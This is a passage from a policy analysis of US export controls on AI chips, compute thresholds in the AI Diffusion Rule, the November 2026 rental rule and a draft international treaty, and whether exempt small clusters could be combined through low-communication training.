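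Slow links between chips also hurt inference if the model is spread over many chips. Zhao and colleagues calculated that DeepSeek's largest model had a theoretical maximum of 67 tokens per second for one user over ordinary 50 GB/s network links, and about 1,200 over 900 GB/s links. Limiting interconnect bandwidth therefore does not separate training from inference cleanly, but limiting arithmetic speed separates them better.

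### The interconnect limit of 2022

The interconnect threshold in the October 2022 rule, 600 GB/s, was the speed of Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training. To stay below it, Nvidia made the A800 from the A100 by slowing the links, and later made the H800 from the H100 in the same way. The figures below are rounded from Nvidia's published specifications:

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Interconnect bandwidth |
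|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 5,000 | 2,000 GB/s | 600 GB/s |
| A800 | 5,000 | 2,000 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H100 | 15,800 | 3,350 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H800 | 15,800 | 3,350 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| H20 | 2,370 | 4,000 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

The H800 had three times the total processing performance (TPP) of the A100, so a Chinese buyer in 2023 could legally get a much better chip than the one the rule was based on.

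*Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, criticises the rule for relying too much on interconnect speed. Manufacturers could understate the speed, or sell chips with adjustable speeds that the buyer could raise later. The rule also made too little allowance for how far a developer could get with a larger number of weaker chips. BIS dropped the interconnect condition in October 2023, which brought the A800 and H800 under export controls.

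### How DeepSeek trained on H800s

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million. Pre-training took about 54 days and covered 14.8 trillion tokens. Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, put the arithmetic at about 250 billion operations per token:

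250 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a little over a third of the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU's AI Act adds duties.

V3 is a "mixture of experts". It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token, sending each token to 8 of 256 specialised parts, called experts, and to one that all tokens share. This saves arithmetic but creates a lot of traffic, because the experts are on different chips. The engineers dealt with the slow links in several ways:

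- They fitted each server of eight H800s with eight fast network cards, to make up for some of the bandwidth Nvidia had removed inside the server.
- They avoided splitting the calculations within a layer across several chips, a common technique that needs very fast links.
- They spread the experts over eight servers but let each token go to no more than four, which halved the worst-case traffic between servers.
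- They wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that let the chips calculate and send data at the same time. Otherwise communication would have taken about as long as calculation.
- They sent much of the data between experts as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

For these methods, the engineers diverted up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, or about 15 per cent, from computation to communication. An H100 cluster would also have needed to divert some units, and DeepSeek does not appear to have published a comparison, so outsiders cannot tell how much computing power it lost because of the slower links alone.

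Overall, each H800 performed about 386 trillion useful operations per second, which is 39 per cent of its 16-bit peak or 20 per cent of its 8-bit peak. The 8-bit peak is the fairer comparison for most of the work. Large runs on unrestricted chips also fall well short of their peak speeds.

The number of chips may have limited DeepSeek more than the reduced bandwidth between them. Its network design could connect up to 16,384 chips, but Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over two thousand. V3 was among the strongest openly available models when it came out, and DeepSeek could have legally bought all the H800s used to train it before the October 2023 rule took effect, through a loophole in the 2022 rule.

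### The H20

After October 2023, Nvidia could no longer stay under the export limits by reducing interconnect bandwidth, so it reduced computing speed instead. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's computing speed, but it has faster memory and the same 900 GB/s interconnect bandwidth. Data-centre chips of its density require notice to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) starting at a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,400. The H20's TPP is about 2,370, so Nvidia could sell it in China without a notice or a licence.

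A company could still train on H20s if it had enough of them. It would need about 13,700 to match the peak computing speed of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, along with far more servers, network equipment and electricity. The H20 did not have this disadvantage for inference, and it could generate a long answer for a user faster than the H100.

In April 2025 the US government began to require licences for the H20, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments. Three months later Nvidia announced that US officials had assured it of licences, according to RCR Wireless' *Nvidia confident on resuming sales of H20 chip to China* (2025). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the controls a "negotiating chip", which suggests that the reversal had more to do with trade talks than with any new assessment of the H20's capabilities.

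### The January 2026 rule and what followed

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. BIS put this into effect on 15 January 2026 with a rule in the Federal Register (2026). The H200 still needs a licence, but BIS now considers applications case by case instead of presuming a denial, if the chip has:

- a TPP below 21,000, and
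- a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

The limits seem to follow existing products. BIS gave the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples, and the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900. A chip within these limits can be good for both training and inference. With a memory bandwidth just under 6,500 GB/s, it could generate up to 93 tokens per second in the earlier example, almost twice as many as the H100. Applicants must declare the interconnect bandwidth, but BIS set no maximum for it. Nvidia had to cut this bandwidth from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s for the H800, but the H200 has the full 900 GB/s.

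BIS instead requires a US laboratory with no stake in the sale to test a sample from every shipment to confirm the declared performance. The exporter must rule out military users and list any Chinese customers who would use the chips remotely. For each product, the TPP shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to American customers. This cap is loose because it rises with American sales and a company with two eligible chips gets an allowance for each.

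Between December 2025 and May 2026 the US government approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, more than 400 times the number DeepSeek used for V3, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Most were slow to arrive, if they arrived at all. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that the approved buyers held back after guidance from Beijing. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) dates the first deliveries to August. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

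On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, including the H20 and H200, to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the previous quarter and gave no reason for stopping, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* describes both chips as still open to licensing. Nvidia therefore chose to stop, and it could resume sales without a change in the rules.

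Chinese companies had also been renting chips in other countries. Since 19 November, a worldwide rule has required a licence for controlled chips going to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS counts linked data centres that share work towards the same total, and that chips already installed can come under the rule if their use changes. The threshold equals about 758 H100s or 758 H200s, but the H200s would have 43 per cent more memory bandwidth, so a limit in TPP restricts work that depends on memory less than it appears to.

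### Why inference chips now help with training

Reinforcement learning has weakened an assumption behind the case for exempting inference chips, which is that training and inference are separate activities. In this training, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The adjusted model then has to generate a new set of attempts. Generating them is inference, and developers do it with the same software they use to serve customers.

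The measured share of training time spent on generation depends heavily on how long the answers are. *History Rhymes* (2025) found that generation took 91 per cent of the time for a mathematics model and 84 per cent for a coding model when answers could run to about 16,000 tokens, and over 95 per cent at 32,000 or more. *SortedRL* (2026) reports 70 per cent at the 16,000-token limit. For a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, *SRT* (2026) found an average of 65 per cent and *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) at least half. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) found 49 per cent with fairly short answers and 58 per cent with longer reasoning.

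The share of time spent on generation can change quickly during training. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that in the first stage of reinforcement learning, generation took 37 per cent of the time for the smaller of two Cantonese models and 23 per cent for the larger. In the second stage, as the models wrote longer chains of reasoning, generation took 81 and 87 per cent respectively.

Some of this time is wasted because chips that finish early wait for the longest answer in the batch. *History Rhymes* recorded one chip that was idle for about 76 per cent of the generation phase. Better scheduling should therefore reduce the share somewhat.

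A share of time is also different from a share of arithmetic. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. If the developer trains once on everything the model writes, generation accounts for only a quarter of the operations:

2 ÷ (2 + 6) = 25 per cent

Generation takes much longer than its arithmetic alone would require because the chips have to wait for data from memory. A developer who moves generation to chips with fast memory and a low total processing performance (TPP) can keep its best chips for the other 75 per cent of the arithmetic.

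*AReaL-Hex* (2025) tested this arrangement with 24 H20s for generation and 24 H800s for training. For the same money, H20s did 2.72 times as much generation as H800s, while H800s did 3.12 times as much training. Five H20s could not match one H800 at training, although the researchers rated them as equal in theory. By Nvidia's figures, it would take nearly seven H20s to match one H800, so poor scaling may explain only part of the shortfall. *HetRL* (2025) proposes spreading reinforcement learning over underused mid-range and older chips in data centres around the world.

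How much this matters for a limit on AI depends on how much of a model's training is reinforcement learning. After pre-training V3 and extending it to longer texts in 2024, DeepSeek used only 5,000 GPU-hours for the rest of its training, less than 0.2 per cent of the total. In the Cantonese project, the second stage of reinforcement learning took 1,697 GPU-hours, against 327 for further pre-training, fine-tuning and preference training together. These figures exclude the original training of the models the project started from, which would have taken far more GPU-hours. The share at leading companies probably lies between these extremes, but they rarely publish it.

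Inference chips can also produce synthetic data, text that one model generates to train another. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the output of its reasoning model, R1. Generating such data requires no parameter updates, so a company could do it on exempt chips anywhere and send the results as ordinary files. There seem to be no public measurements of how much computing developers use for it.

### Exempting chips that are poor at training

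The most direct approach is to exempt chips that physically cannot train models. A manufacturer could build one model's parameters permanently into a chip's circuits, so that the owner could run that model but never alter it. The chip would be easy to classify and hard to misuse, except for generating synthetic data. But it would become obsolete when the model did, so few buyers would want it.

A chip that handled only low-precision numbers would be more useful, since inference tolerates rounding errors better than training does. But engineers have already worked around such limits. The H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up long series of 8-bit products, and in one of DeepSeek's tests this caused errors of nearly 2 per cent. DeepSeek's engineers moved the partial sums to more precise circuits on the same chip after every 128 elements. A regulator would have to check that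 an exempt chip had no such circuits.

Capping arithmetic speed but not memory bandwidth would produce chips like the H20. Exempting these chips would let hospitals, schools and small companies run AI models without a licence, and pre-training on them is slow and expensive. Their use in reinforcement learning is a serious objection, but a developer would still need other chips to update the model, and a strong base model to start from. If those other chips were tightly limited, exempt H20s could speed up training but could not easily replace them. The exemption is much less safe when a country already has plenty of strong chips, because the H20s would then relieve a bottleneck.

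An exemption could also depend on declared use. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the November 2026 rule on rented computing does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. These systems run on the same chips as language models, so how well the exemption works depends on how much the data centre knows about what its customers are doing.

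### Fixing which chips may be linked

RAND, an American research organisation, has published a proposal that relies less on the owner's intentions. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, Kulp and Gonzales looked for technical features that would justify exempting chips from the US controls. One idea was for the manufacturer to sell chips in fixed sets, much like BIS's 2023 example, in which up to 256 chips work together at full speed but share an outside link of 1 GB/s. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists fixed sets as a way to limit what exported chips can do in restricted countries.

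A fixed set would close the gap that DeepSeek used when it added network cards, because the limit would cover all data leaving the group. It would also make large-scale pre-training very slow. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, one set of 256 H800s would have needed this long to pre-train V3:

2,664,000 GPU-hours ÷ 256 ≈ 10,400 hours, or 434 days

A run of 10^25 FLOP would take more than three years.

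Fixed sets would do little to stop generation for reinforcement learning. At DeepSeek's rate of 1,850 tokens per second per chip, and with 8 bytes for each token and its probability, the whole set would send out:

256 × 1,850 × 8 ≈ 3.8 million bytes per second

This is less than half a per cent of the 1 GB/s allowance. The updated model, which has to be sent the other way, is much larger. A model with 32 billion parameters at 16 bits is 64 GB and would take 64 seconds to send. *SortedRL* cites 15 to 20 minutes for one round of generation with a model of that size, so the delay would be tolerable.

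Regulators could respond by slowing the incoming link much further. At 10 megabytes per second, the same update would take almost two hours, which would badly disrupt reinforcement learning. A company that only served customers could accept the delay, since it might change its model once a month. Developers would probably respond by compressing the updates or training with older versions of the model. The chips could still generate synthetic data as before.

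Choosing the size of the set is also difficult. DeepSeek spreads V3 over 144 chips when generating answers, which would fit in a set of 256 but not in a set of 16. As models grow, companies will ask for larger sets, which are also better for training. Chips also fail, so the maker would need a way to replace them without letting the owner combine several small sets into a bigger one.

Owners with a reason to break the restriction would also have the chips for years, and one successful method might work on every chip of the same design. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) favours controls built into chips because they could reduce the need for blanket export bans, but that benefit depends on the hardware being secure. The mechanism also limits only the size of each set. Eight sets of 256 contain 2,048 chips, as many as DeepSeek used, so the exemption would need a cap on how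 many sets one owner could hold.

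## Small clusters and academic buyers

A regulator can also exempt any chip, however powerful, if the owner has only a few. A university department with eight H100s cannot train a frontier model, but applying for a licence could be as much work for it as for a large company. This exemption needs a limit on the number of chips and a rule about whose chips to add together.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose one number in January 2025, in the AI Diffusion Rule, and another in November 2026, in a rule on rented computing. Between the two, researchers who want to halt the development of superintelligence put a much lower number in a draft treaty. An H100 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 989 × 16 = 15,824, so the three thresholds convert as follows:

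AI Diffusion Rule: 26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 1,700 H100s

Draft treaty: 253,184 ÷ 15,824 = 16 H100s

November 2026 rule: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

| | H100s | What the threshold applies to | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | 1,700 | One buyer's purchases in a calendar year | 7 days | 69 days |
| Draft treaty | 16 | Chips at one site or in one network | 2 years | 20 years |
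| November 2026 rule | 758 | Computing that a data centre provides to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries | 15 days | 154 days |

The times optimistically assume that the chips run at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed. DeepSeek got about 40 per cent of that assumed speed from each chip when it trained V3, so a similar run would take roughly two and a half times as long.

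### The exception for small orders in the AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with an exception for companies based in 18 allied countries. Most other countries not under an arms embargo would each have had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

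License Exception Low Processing Performance let a buyer in those countries receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. BIS considered this "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". The White House expected the users to be mainly universities, medical institutions and research organisations, but the exception did not require a buyer to be any of these. A full year's allowance would have cost about $53 million at 2025 prices, more than most hospitals and small firms could afford.

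BIS designed the count to stop a buyer from splitting its orders:

1. The limit covered everything a buyer received under the exception in a calendar year, from all sellers together.
2. The "buyer" was the ultimate parent company, so subsidiaries shared one allowance.
3. Before shipping, the exporter had to obtain a signed statement that the buyer had not used up its allowance, and send BIS a copy within 30 days of the export.
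4. The exporter had to notify BIS before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.
5. The buyer had to tell BIS when it reached the annual limit.

Exporters had to ship directly to the buyer. They could not use the exception for sales through distributors or for transfers inside a country.

The count depended heavily on the buyer's honesty, since an exporter could not see what other exporters had sold. BIS would have received all the signed statements, but the wording it prescribed did not include the size of the order. A buyer could have avoided the notice requirement by placing nine orders of fewer than 200 H100s each. To check the total, BIS would have had to add up customs declarations after the chips had left.

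A buyer could also have found other companies to place orders for it. Each unrelated company had its own allowance, and a smuggler could register several. These purchases would not have reduced the country's allocation, because BIS planned to count only licensed chips towards it. Ten buyers using their full allowance for three years could have received:

10 × 3 × 1,700 = 51,000 H100s

That is slightly more than the country's whole allocation. The nuclear safeguards agreements avoid this problem by capping each country's total exempt material.

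The allowance was also large for one buyer. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, 1,700 chips could have pre-trained V3 in about 65 days:

2,664,000 GPU-hours ÷ 1,700 ≈ 1,570 hours

This did not necessarily defeat the rule's purpose, because BIS was trying to keep foreign buyers behind the frontier, not to stop them from training capable models. But V3 was a recent model, released less than a month before BIS published the rule.

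In May 2025, before exporters had to comply, BIS announced that it would replace the rule. It never enforced the exception or the rest of the rule's licensing system, so there is no record of whether buyers would have abused the exception.

### Sixteen H100s

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, believes that superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for MIRI under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval and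 that the governing body could pause them.

Governments would have 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and put it under monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they were, but smaller clusters might have to move into a monitored data centre. Their owners, such as universities, would keep legal title and use the chips remotely.

Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if their servers exchange data at more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are networked to work together. The limit covers computing speed (TPP) and also memory, which is capped at 16 × 80 = 1,280 GB. For example, an owner could have 106 H20s under the TPP limit but only 13 under the memory limit, because each H20 has 96 GB of memory.

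Scher and colleagues give several reasons for choosing 16:

- Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so an unmonitored owner could do small training runs but would find a banned one impractical.
- The chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many.
- Data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, but those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A limit below 16 would be harder still to enforce.

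They call the number a best guess and suggest that it might have to fall to eight.

The first reason doesn't account for another limit in the draft, which bars owners from using more than 10^23 FLOP to further train a model that existed before the treaty. On the same assumptions, an unmonitored laboratory with 16 H100s could exceed that limit after 73 days. Reinforcement learning would take longer, but 16 still seems too high for this part of the treaty.

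The number also covers less hardware as chips improve. An ordinary H100 server contains eight chips, so an owner could have two such servers. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, and one server with eight of them exceeds the threshold:

8 × 36,000 = 288,000 TPP, or about 18 H100s

### Objections to the number

Some critics think a limit of 16 H100s is far too low. The largest recent training runs used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s nearly 2,000 years at 16 bits and half their peak speed. One argument is that because no existing model has caused a catastrophe, a limit is strict enough if it makes such a run take 50 years. By that standard, clusters of about 64 H100s could be allowed even if training methods were ten times as efficient.

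The memory figures also support the critics' argument. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 1,280 GB is enough for a model of around 80 billion parameters. Training the largest models would require constantly moving data in and out of slower storage.

At 8-bit precision, the H100 runs twice as fast, which lowers the critics' figure to 32 and removes half of the disagreement about speed. The rest comes mainly from the training limit. The critics want to prevent training runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, while the draft bans any above 10^24, a limit 500 times lower. Anyone who accepts the 10^24 limit has little reason to want a larger unmonitored cluster.

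The critics' tenfold allowance for better methods is also small. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of AI ability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate, developers would use up the allowance in about two years. The same trend would undermine the limit of 16. To prevent the same level of ability, it would have to fall to about 0.6 of an H100 after three years:

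16 ÷ 3³ ≈ 0.6

A little more than one RTX 5090 gaming card would exceed that. This is partly why the drafters want to restrict AI research, since they doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

Another objection is that any threshold might be too high. If someone could build superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP, a single H100 could do it in little more than a day, and no inspectorate could prevent that. This is a reason to doubt that a hardware limit can work for decades, but not a reason to set a different threshold today.

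### Research and consumer devices in the draft treaty

The draft treaty has no exemption for universities or for consumer products as such. Gaming cards count if an owner can use them effectively for AI. With RTX 5090s, an owner would cross the threshold at 38 cards:

38 × 6,700 = 254,600 TPP

At list price, the 38 cards would cost about $76,000, much less than 16 H100s, although actual prices in 2026 were several times higher. Hardly any household owns that many cards, but a small company or a group of hobbyists might.

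Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. One RTX 5090 is about 0.4 H100-equivalents, so a shop could sell single cards unmonitored. The drafters decided against registering every loose chip because they expected few to remain outside known clusters. That may be true of H100s but is unlikely for gaming cards. The draft forbids splitting a cluster or moving chips between sites to avoid monitoring, but it does not limit how many small clusters one country may have.

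Research is subject to separate rules. Work on a particular application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general AI abilities. The governing body could let projects such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. The draft restricts research into much better ways of training general models, and into training them across scattered sites, even if the research uses only one chip. Much of the machine-learning research at universities could therefore be restricted. The draft defines permitted work by its purpose, regardless of whether a university or a company does it.

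### Renting to Chinese companies under the November 2026 rule

The November 2026 rule requires a licence for controlled chips if the exporter has reason to know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. In effect, it exempts smaller rentals. Lawyers describe the customers as both "companies" and "entities", so it is unclear whether the rule covers Chinese universities.

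An older control may still apply below the threshold. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS now maintains that chips are exported "for" a Chinese entity if that entity rents more than half of a data centre's computing power. Suppose a data centre with 1,000 H100s rents 600 to one Chinese company. Those 600 chips provide only 9.5 million TPP, but they make up 60 per cent of the data centre's capacity, so the exporter would need a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier rentals of this kind contestable.

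BIS adds data centres together when they are "linked", meaning that a physical or digital network lets them share resources and work as one pool. If two sites each rent 500 H100s to Chinese companies, the result depends on how they operate:

Separate sites: 500 × 15,824 ≈ 7.9 million TPP each, below the threshold

Linked sites: 1,000 × 15,824 ≈ 15.8 million TPP, above it

The test therefore depends on how the operator runs the sites, whereas the draft treaty also uses a measurable connection speed. An operator could normally keep its sites separate but connect them when a customer wanted more computing power, and someone would have to notice this change of use.

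The rule does not appear to add up what one customer rents from unconnected operators. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s from each of five data centres, 3,750 in all, without any of them crossing the threshold. The 2025 exception handled this better for purchases because it counted what each buyer received from all its suppliers.

BIS gave more attention to changes after export. If a Norwegian data centre bought 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later rented 800 of them to a Chinese company, it would then need authorisation, even though no chip had moved and the original export had been lawful. When chips are sold without a licence, the exporter must warn the recipient about this duty, according to National Law Review. Data centres that already provided this much computing to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to get a licence.

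Exporters must also find out how a data centre checks its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not explain, BIS presumes that the exporter knows about the restricted use. BIS also expects exporters to look beyond the direct customer. Training a model for a Chinese company counts as restricted use even if the company using the chips is from an unrestricted country. These rules give exporters a strong reason to ask questions, but they still depend on the data centre's answers.

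The exemption for "commercial recommender systems" covers only those "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, based on information such as what a user has watched or bought. Claiming the exemption requires filing an online report, and there appears to be no limit on the amount of computing. The word "exclusively" means a cluster should lose the exemption if it recommends videos by day and trains a language model at night.

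### What replaced the 2025 exception

The November 2026 rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its national allocations and its exceptions for small orders and for companies in allied countries. It kept an exception for exports to companies that develop, make or store the controlled chips and computers. The rule's effect on a university depends on where the university is.

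Poland was not among the 18 allied countries, so a Polish university would have had to stay within the allowance of 1,700 H100s or use a licence. It can now generally buy any number without a licence. BIS added a licence requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, so a Malaysian university that could have bought 1,700 H100s under the old exception now needs a licence for a single chip.

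Companies with American headquarters do not need this licence for their data centres in those five countries if the exporter reports monthly what it ships and to whom. An American cloud company can therefore install thousands of H100s in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian university can buy eight. BIS cited the risk that buyers in these countries would divert chips to China. An exception with a low annual limit would have addressed that risk with less burden on the university.

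### How large academic clusters are

Several universities and national research centres have clusters much larger than 16 H100s. The table gives the size of their main AI systems in 2025 in H100-equivalents. The GH200 combines an ordinary processor with a graphics chip about as fast as an H100, and a B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

| Cluster | AI chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford University, Marlowe | 248 H100s | 248 |
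| Princeton University, language and AI cluster | 300 H100s | 300 |
| University of Texas at Austin, Vista | 600 GH200s | About 600 |
| Institute of Science Tokyo, TSUBAME4.0 | 960 H100s | 960 |
| University of Florida, HiPerGator | 504 B200s | About 1,150 |
| University of Bristol, Isambard-AI (UK national system) | 5,448 GH200s | About 5,450 |
| Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, Alps | 10,752 GH200s | About 10,750 |
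| Jülich Supercomputing Centre, JUPITER (Germany) | About 24,000 GH200s | About 24,000 |

Every cluster in the table would need monitoring under the draft treaty, and the smallest is more than 15 times the threshold. A limit of 16 mainly exempts individual research groups that own a server or two. The larger clusters pose some risk. On the drafters' assumptions, Princeton's 300 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 39 days.

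The first five systems fit within the 2025 allowance of 1,700 H100s and the three national ones exceed it, so the allowance was about the right size for a single university. Switzerland was not on the list of allied countries, and its national centre would have needed more than six years of allowances to buy a machine the size of Alps. With a licence, Alps would have used about a fifth of Switzerland's allocation.

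The division between university and national systems may not last. The University of Texas planned to use about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in Horizon, a system due in 2026. Those chips are equivalent to at least 9,000 H100s. Under a fixed threshold, universities would soon need a licence for ordinary purchases, but a threshold that rose with the market would let other small buyers train stronger models every year.

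Academic centres also train large models. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss centre used Alps to train Apertus, an open model that they released in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens. At about six operations per parameter for each token, the total was:

6 × 70 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about six times the draft treaty's limit and more than the 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek used to pre-train V3.

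### Size, owner or purpose

An exemption based on the owner would be simple to apply to well-known universities, but it would have exempted Apertus regardless of its size. If a model of that scale is dangerous, it is no safer because a university trained it, and publishing it lets anyone get a copy. Universities also work with companies and armed forces, and the US government restricts exports to several Chinese universities because of their military research. An unscrupulous company could exploit the exemption by setting up a research institute or renting a university's spare capacity. Ownership is more useful for deciding whose chips to add together, as BIS did in 2025 when it counted them by parent company.

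A cluster's purpose is closer than its size to what governments care about. A cluster that models proteins poses little of the risk that the draft treaty addresses, however large it is. But a university cluster may run hundreds of projects a month, some on proteins and others on language models, and its owner can switch between them in minutes. To check a cluster's purpose, a regulator would have to inspect the work itself, an intrusion that a small-cluster exemption is meant to avoid.

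Size is the best basis for an exemption without monitoring, because a regulator can check it from sales records and a count of the chips. A size limit cannot distinguish academics from companies, since DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s were only about a fifth more than the 2025 allowance. But it does not need to if it is low enough that no owner below it can do much harm. The limit would have to cover all of an owner's chips, including rented ones, and exempt clusters would also need a national limit on their total size. Otherwise, many small clusters could provide as much computing power as one large one, and they could train a single model if their owners could connect them well enough.

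Universities with larger clusters could then receive easier terms based on what they use the chips for. The draft treaty has a version of this, since its governing body may presume approval for safe kinds of research between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. A university would accept monitoring in return for a quick answer. This would suit universities like Princeton and Florida better than raising the unmonitored limit to more than 1,000 H100s for every owner.

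## Combining exempt devices into one large training run

A cluster of 16 H100s, the most that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, is too slow to break the treaty's training limit by itself. Suppose it runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a reasonable rate for a well-managed run. It would reach 10^24 FLOP after about five years:

10^24 ÷ (16 × 989.5 × 10^12 × 0.4) ≈ 158 million seconds

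The drafters' figure of two years assumes that the chips use faster 8-bit arithmetic and run at half their peak speed. Few developers would wait that long, because someone who started later with better chips and methods could overtake them. Runs much longer than a year appear unlikely under current conditions, according to *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI computing.

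The threshold works only if the clusters stay separate. If they could be joined with no loss of efficiency, five of them could finish the training run in a year, and sixty could finish it in a month.

A gaming card at the export threshold has about 0.3 times the performance of an H100 (4,800 ÷ 15,824), so the million cards that Chinese companies reportedly bought in 2026 would nominally equal about 300,000 H100s. The largest data centres were about that size at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At 40 per cent of peak speed, the cards could match the largest recent training runs, of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, in 48 days, though in practice they would take much longer.

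### Why the nominal total is too high

TPP is based on a chip's highest rate, which Nvidia's gaming cards reach only when they add up results at reduced precision. Training normally needs more precise addition, which limits an RTX 4090D to about 147 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 0.15 of an H100. Nvidia's workstation cards generally don't slow down like this, so the size of the reduction depends on the mix of cards. If all one million cards were gaming cards, the total would fall to the equivalent of about 150,000 H100s.

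Memory is a bigger obstacle, especially for cards with separate owners. Training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a 24 GB card can hold a model of at most 1.5 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model needs 1,120 GB, the memory of 47 such cards or 14 H100s, plus room for intermediate results. The 47 cards have to exchange data constantly because each holds only a piece of the model.

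Exchanging results after every step is another obstacle. Epoch AI calculated that a single exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 would take about eight days over a typical home connection, with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. The whole run would take 5,000 years. This estimate applies to devices scattered among homes and offices, but most of the million Chinese cards are presumably in company servers with much faster networks.

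Adding devices also makes failures more frequent:

Time between failures in the cluster = time between failures of one chip ÷ number of chips

If each card fails once a year on average, a million cards have a failure every 32 seconds. In ordinary training every chip waits for the others, so one failure stops the whole run. Google researchers simulated this in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), assuming one failure per chip per year. They calculated how much of the chips' time would go into useful work:

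| Simulated chips | Ordinary training | One group that can continue with fewer chips | 16 groups that train independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 99% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 93% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 86% |

Independent groups do much better because a failure stops only the group in which it happens. The researchers had thousands of real chips, not millions, so they estimated these figures with a model of failures. They assumed that a broken chip eventually comes back, whereas a volunteer may leave for good.

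### How low-communication training works

Low-communication training lets each site work alone for long periods. Google DeepMind researchers published the best-known method, DiLoCo, in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Every site receives the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy for a fixed number of steps, H, without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far its parameters have moved and sends out the differences.
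4. The sites average these differences and use the result to update the shared model.
5. Every site loads the updated model and begins the next round.

For M sites, the average in step 4 is:

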